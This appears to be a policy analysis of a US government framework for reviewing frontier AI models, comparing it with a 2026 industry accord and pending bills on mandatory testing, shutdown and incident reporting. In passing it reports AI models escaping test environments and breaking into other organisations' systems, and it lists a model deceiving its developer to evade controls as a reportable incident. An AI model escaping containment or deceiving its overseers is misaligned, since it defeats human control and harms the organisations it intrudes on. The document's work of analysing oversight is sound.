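### Whether the framework has a legal basis

The order names no statute for the framework and cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Protect Democracy claims that the government set up the review process without "legal authority of any kind", but that is too strong if the framework is really voluntary. Agencies don't need a special law to ask a company for access to its software, test it with permission and report what they find. CAISI had been doing this under agreements since 2024. The agencies do need funds that Congress has made available for such work, and they have to stay within their ordinary missions, but these requirements are much easier to meet than finding a law written for the framework.

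The framework needs more legal authority if officials use it to compel developers. The "chokepoint state" article argues that courts would quickly stop a permitting process with no plausible statute behind it. Officials need very little authority to suggest that a developer leave a customer off its partner list, as long as the developer is free to ignore them. But if they would punish the developer for ignoring them, they need a statute that allows the punishment, and export control law is the only one they have used against a model's release so far.

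The administration can't easily defend the framework as voluntary while also stopping developers from refusing. To stop refusals, it has to name a law, and a court can then examine that law.

### The draft of May 24

The May 24 draft executive order, which the government withheld from Protect Democracy, is the only record it has identified on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. Bot Mutiny reports that the draft includes ONCD's discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows.

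The draft is dated three days after Trump cancelled the first signing, nine days before he signed the order, and more than two months before the framework was finished. The lawyers were commenting on a plan, before officials had settled the terms of the review or restricted anyone's model.

Little can be inferred from this. The Office of Legal Counsel normally reviews executive orders before a president signs them, so its involvement was routine. The discussion could be a careful analysis or a couple of brief comments. The search also left out the NSA and CISA, which may have their own legal advice.

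Still, the four offices that searched cited no later record that analyses the framework itself. The lawyers may have thought a voluntary scheme needed no further analysis, which would fit the government's public position. Or perhaps nobody asked them about the harder questions, such as whether officials could insist on approving a developer's customers. The draft might show which explanation is right, but the government claims it is privileged.

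### What evidence would settle it

Government files already contain some of the evidence that would show whether the framework is voluntary or compulsory. The rest depends on what companies and officials do next.

| Evidence | Suggests a voluntary system | Suggests a compulsory one |
|---|---|---|
| A developer declines to submit a model that clearly qualifies | It releases the model on schedule and keeps its federal contracts | Commerce restricts the model, or the developer loses contracts soon afterwards |
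| Officials object to a release date or a partner | The developer sometimes goes ahead anyway, without consequences | Developers always give way, or officials mention other legal powers |
| The text of the framework | Developers may leave at any time | Release depends on finishing the review or on official consent |
| The 28 withheld messages to AI labs about trusted partners | Officials give advice that labs can ignore | Officials give instructions |
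| Later export restrictions | Commerce applies published criteria to every developer | Commerce restricts only developers that stayed out of the reviews |

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the criteria through the holding category for new technologies on its control list, setting out which technical features of a model cause concern. Developers would then know when they faced a binding rule, and could decide separately whether to take part in the voluntary review.

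A developer's refusal would be the most informative test of whether the framework is voluntary, but the first to refuse would take the risk for everyone else. That developer would also need a model good enough for officials to care about, and the companies with such models have the most to lose.

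## The September accord and proposals for mandatory review

On September 29, 2026, two months after the White House finished the framework, Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump posted the two-page accord on Truth Social, whereas the White House had not published the framework's text. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make some kinds of review mandatory.

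### What the six companies promised

"Super intelligence" here just means AI. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the new term but left existing legal definitions unchanged. The new name therefore shouldn't affect which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. By December the White House named SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI and Amazon's complaint set off the Fable 5 shutdown.

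Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the Accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into systems by themselves.
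2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

This goes well beyond the order, which measures only hacking ability and only around the time of release. The wording about break-ins reflects events that summer. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

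The Accord has no reported link to the framework. None of the four layers involves showing a model to the government, so a company could keep every promise in the Accord without submitting anything to the NSA. The auditor works for the company and reports to its board.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing them, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

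Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the Accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start".

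### The task force and its dates

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. The order had given Clayton's office no role, so his appointment restores some of the influence the intelligence side lost in the spring.

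The group formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The framework reportedly has no process for public incident reports. An instruction to report to officials would fill only part of that gap, because the public might still not learn about the incidents.

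The Accord set no dates. On December 3, the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which the White House published that evening. A Reuters story, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the same schedule:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
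| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders should be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, which makes these promises more useful than the Accord alone. But the auditors have no deadline. Companies must also hire them up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet before anyone has tested those standards. The first round of audits can probably show that the controls exist, but it is unlikely to show that they work.

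### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the most direct alternative to the framework on July 21. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061; U.S. Senate, 2026) would keep the NSA as the reviewer but make review mandatory. Warner's announcement (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes required testing of the most advanced models in a secure environment before deployment.

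The bill would require developers to register their frontier models and give the NSA each model's weights, with details of how it runs, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists the bill's other provisions, including a public registry, an NSA test bed, incident databases and an AI Risk Board based at NIST. A company that didn't comply would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

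That minimum is low enough that a leading AI company might well pay it to launch early. A developer that ignored the law and sold its model for a year would owe at least $36.5 million, though the actual fine could be much higher.

S.5061 goes further than the order by calling for the model weights themselves. The order refers to "access", which a developer could provide from its own servers. Testers would find the weights easier to work with, but handing them over would make the risk of theft from the government permanent.

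The published summaries describe a duty to hand over the model but mention no power for the NSA to block its release. If the bill grants no such power, it is closer to compulsory notice than to a licence. A developer could then submit a dangerous model, wait three weeks and legally sell it, unless officials could stop the sale under another law.

### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced after the summer's incidents by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, addresses that later stage. It would require companies that operate AI models to be able to shut them down and to cut off dangerous users. According to Faegre Drinker, a company that did either would have 15 days to report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. After a covered incident, the secretary could order corrective action. Fines could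 reach $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations.

The FRONTIER Act goes further into the question of when a shutdown is justified. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a text dated July 22. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that its developer uses only internally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out the limits on that power:

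- A provisional order needs a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
- Every order must give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it.
- The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal court in Washington.

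Had the FRONTIER Act applied to the June restrictions on Anthropic, Lutnick would have had to explain in writing why a jailbreak posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could have answered that weaker models found the same software flaws. But a provisional order could have lasted 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline, so the Act might not have brought the model back sooner.

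Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside bodies would also routinely assess the safety policies, governance and risk monitoring of "very large" frontier developers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether these assessors were still independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill. The Accord provides no comparable check on the auditors that its signatories will choose and pay.

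Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, even if nobody was harmed. Such incidents would include theft of a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and a developer losing control of a model. Under the analysis's reading, loss of control covers any escape from a test environment, so OpenAI would have had to report July's escape within 72 hours even if its models had not reached Hugging Face.

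### A testing bill and a discussion draft

In 2025, before the order was issued, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938). It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says the fine for noncompliance would be at least $1 million a day and the department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme.

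S.2938 would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can work out in advance whether its system is covered, which it can't do with the NSA's secret threshold. But the number of operations is a poor measure of the risk from a small model built for one dangerous task. Google considered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber risky enough to restrict, and a model of that kind could easily fall below the bill's threshold.

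The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a 269-page discussion draft that its sponsors released for comment days after Trump signed the order. According to Roll Call, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, lead the effort, joined by two more members from each party. The draft's most disputed provision would block state laws on AI development for three years. Without that provision, states could write their own testing rules while Congress delays.

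None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. S.5061 and the Kill Switch Act were still pending in September. At the end of that month, Duball said Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

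Another idea falls between self-policing and a government reviewer. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed a body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire specialists at industry salaries, but it could also end up serving its largest members, as smaller developers already fear the framework will.

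### Repairs to the order itself

The Federation of American Scientists proposed two more modest changes in October, neither of which would make the review compulsory. One would have federally funded research centres check the NSA's work. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them. It accepts that the extra check would take time and money, but considers both manageable.

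Capacity may be a bigger problem than the federation acknowledges. One of the centres it names, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already runs the platform behind Gold Eagle, and critics doubt that the institute's disclosure team can keep up with the reports.

The other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means an organisation would qualify because of what it does, such as running a power grid. NIST could publish them without naming any partner, so this looks like the easiest of the proposed improvements to make.

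### The schemes side by side

The discussion draft is missing from this comparison because its best-known provision concerns state laws rather than federal review.

| Scheme | Which models | Who reviews | When | Penalty | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | Those above a secret hacking threshold; reportedly closed models only | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None in the order | Nothing so far |
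| The Accord | Frontier models of six companies | Company staff, a hired auditor and a board committee | During training and deployment | None | The commitments; no reported duty to publish audits |
| S.5061 | Frontier models | NSA | At least 21 days before sale | At least $100,000 a day | A registry of models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models that companies operate | Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident | Up to $20 million a day | No reported duty; incident reports go to the secretary |
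| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models; outside assessment for very large developers | Licensed assessors and the Secretary of Commerce | Assessments, plus suspension when a catastrophe is imminent | Suspension of the model | No reported duty to publish assessments |
| S.2938 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Before sale | At least $1 million a day | No reported duty |

### Is voluntary review enough?

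Developers that suspect a problem with their model have the most reason to skip a voluntary review, even though those models most need it. Critics argue that the threat of export controls already compels the leading companies to take part. Even if they are right, a newcomer with a strong model and no federal contracts might not feel the same pressure. S.5061 would apply to the newcomer too, but the bill's minimum fine might be too small to persuade it to comply.

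Officials can also change the framework without telling anyone outside it, and the next president could scrap it. Five Democratic senators, including Warner, complained to the administration on August 4 about opaque standards and "ad hoc, case-by-case regulation", according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Publishing the framework would help, but only a statute would stop officials from changing the terms at will. However, Congress is slow to revise laws. It has let the 2015 information-sharing law lapse twice despite support from both parties, and a technical threshold written into law in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2029.

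The narrow focus on hacking is the easiest weakness to fix. The agencies could add biological or chemical tests to a voluntary scheme without a new law, and CAISI's agreements may already allow some of these tests. A mandatory scheme could be just as narrow if Congress wrote it that way. The Accord covers more dangers, but it lets the companies set the standards.

Delay seems the least serious objection to mandatory review, at least under S.5061. The bill's 21-day minimum is shorter than the order's 30-day maximum, and a developer could use the time to finish its own tests. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the public did, so at least one developer already works to a similar schedule. However, a developer might have to wait the full 21 days for a small update that officials could have cleared in an afternoon. An exemption for minor changes would help, though "minor" may be hard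 to define.

Agency capacity is a more serious concern. Under a voluntary scheme, officials can turn models away or concentrate on the few that worry them, but a law would oblige them to receive every model that qualified. The effect of a staff shortage would depend on how Congress writes the deadline. If a developer may launch after 21 days whether or not the NSA has tested the model, some models would be released unexamined, which is the worse outcome for computer security. If the developer must wait for approval, the shortage would create a queue, which is the worse outcome for competition because a company with political connections may be reviewed sooner. More staff would reduce both problems.

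Political misuse is the best reason to fear a mandatory system. A federal judge has found that the Pentagon retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic, and a power to withhold approval would give officials another way to punish a company they disliked. But the voluntary system hasn't prevented this kind of pressure, and it gives developers few procedures for contesting it. A power that required written findings, expiry dates and a hearing would be easier to challenge than a phone call followed by an export-control letter. Combining S.5061's duty to hand over a model with the FRONTIER Act's limits on stopping one would probably protect developers better than the current system does, provided that Congress also stopped officials from using export controls to get around those limits, since companies would otherwise face the mandatory system as well as the current one.

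The last objection is that foreign developers would gain. Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind the best closed ones in early December. If a compulsory review added its full 21 days to every American release, that lead would shrink to 72 days. Later reviews wouldn't shrink it further, because every release would be delayed by the same amount and American developers could keep working on their next models in the meantime. The shorter lead is a real drawback, but not obviously a decisive one.

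A law might also reach some foreign companies. S.5061 applies when a developer introduces a model into interstate or foreign commerce, which could cover a Chinese company selling access to American customers. It would be much less effective against weights that anyone can download from a server abroad, because the developer would be hard to fine.
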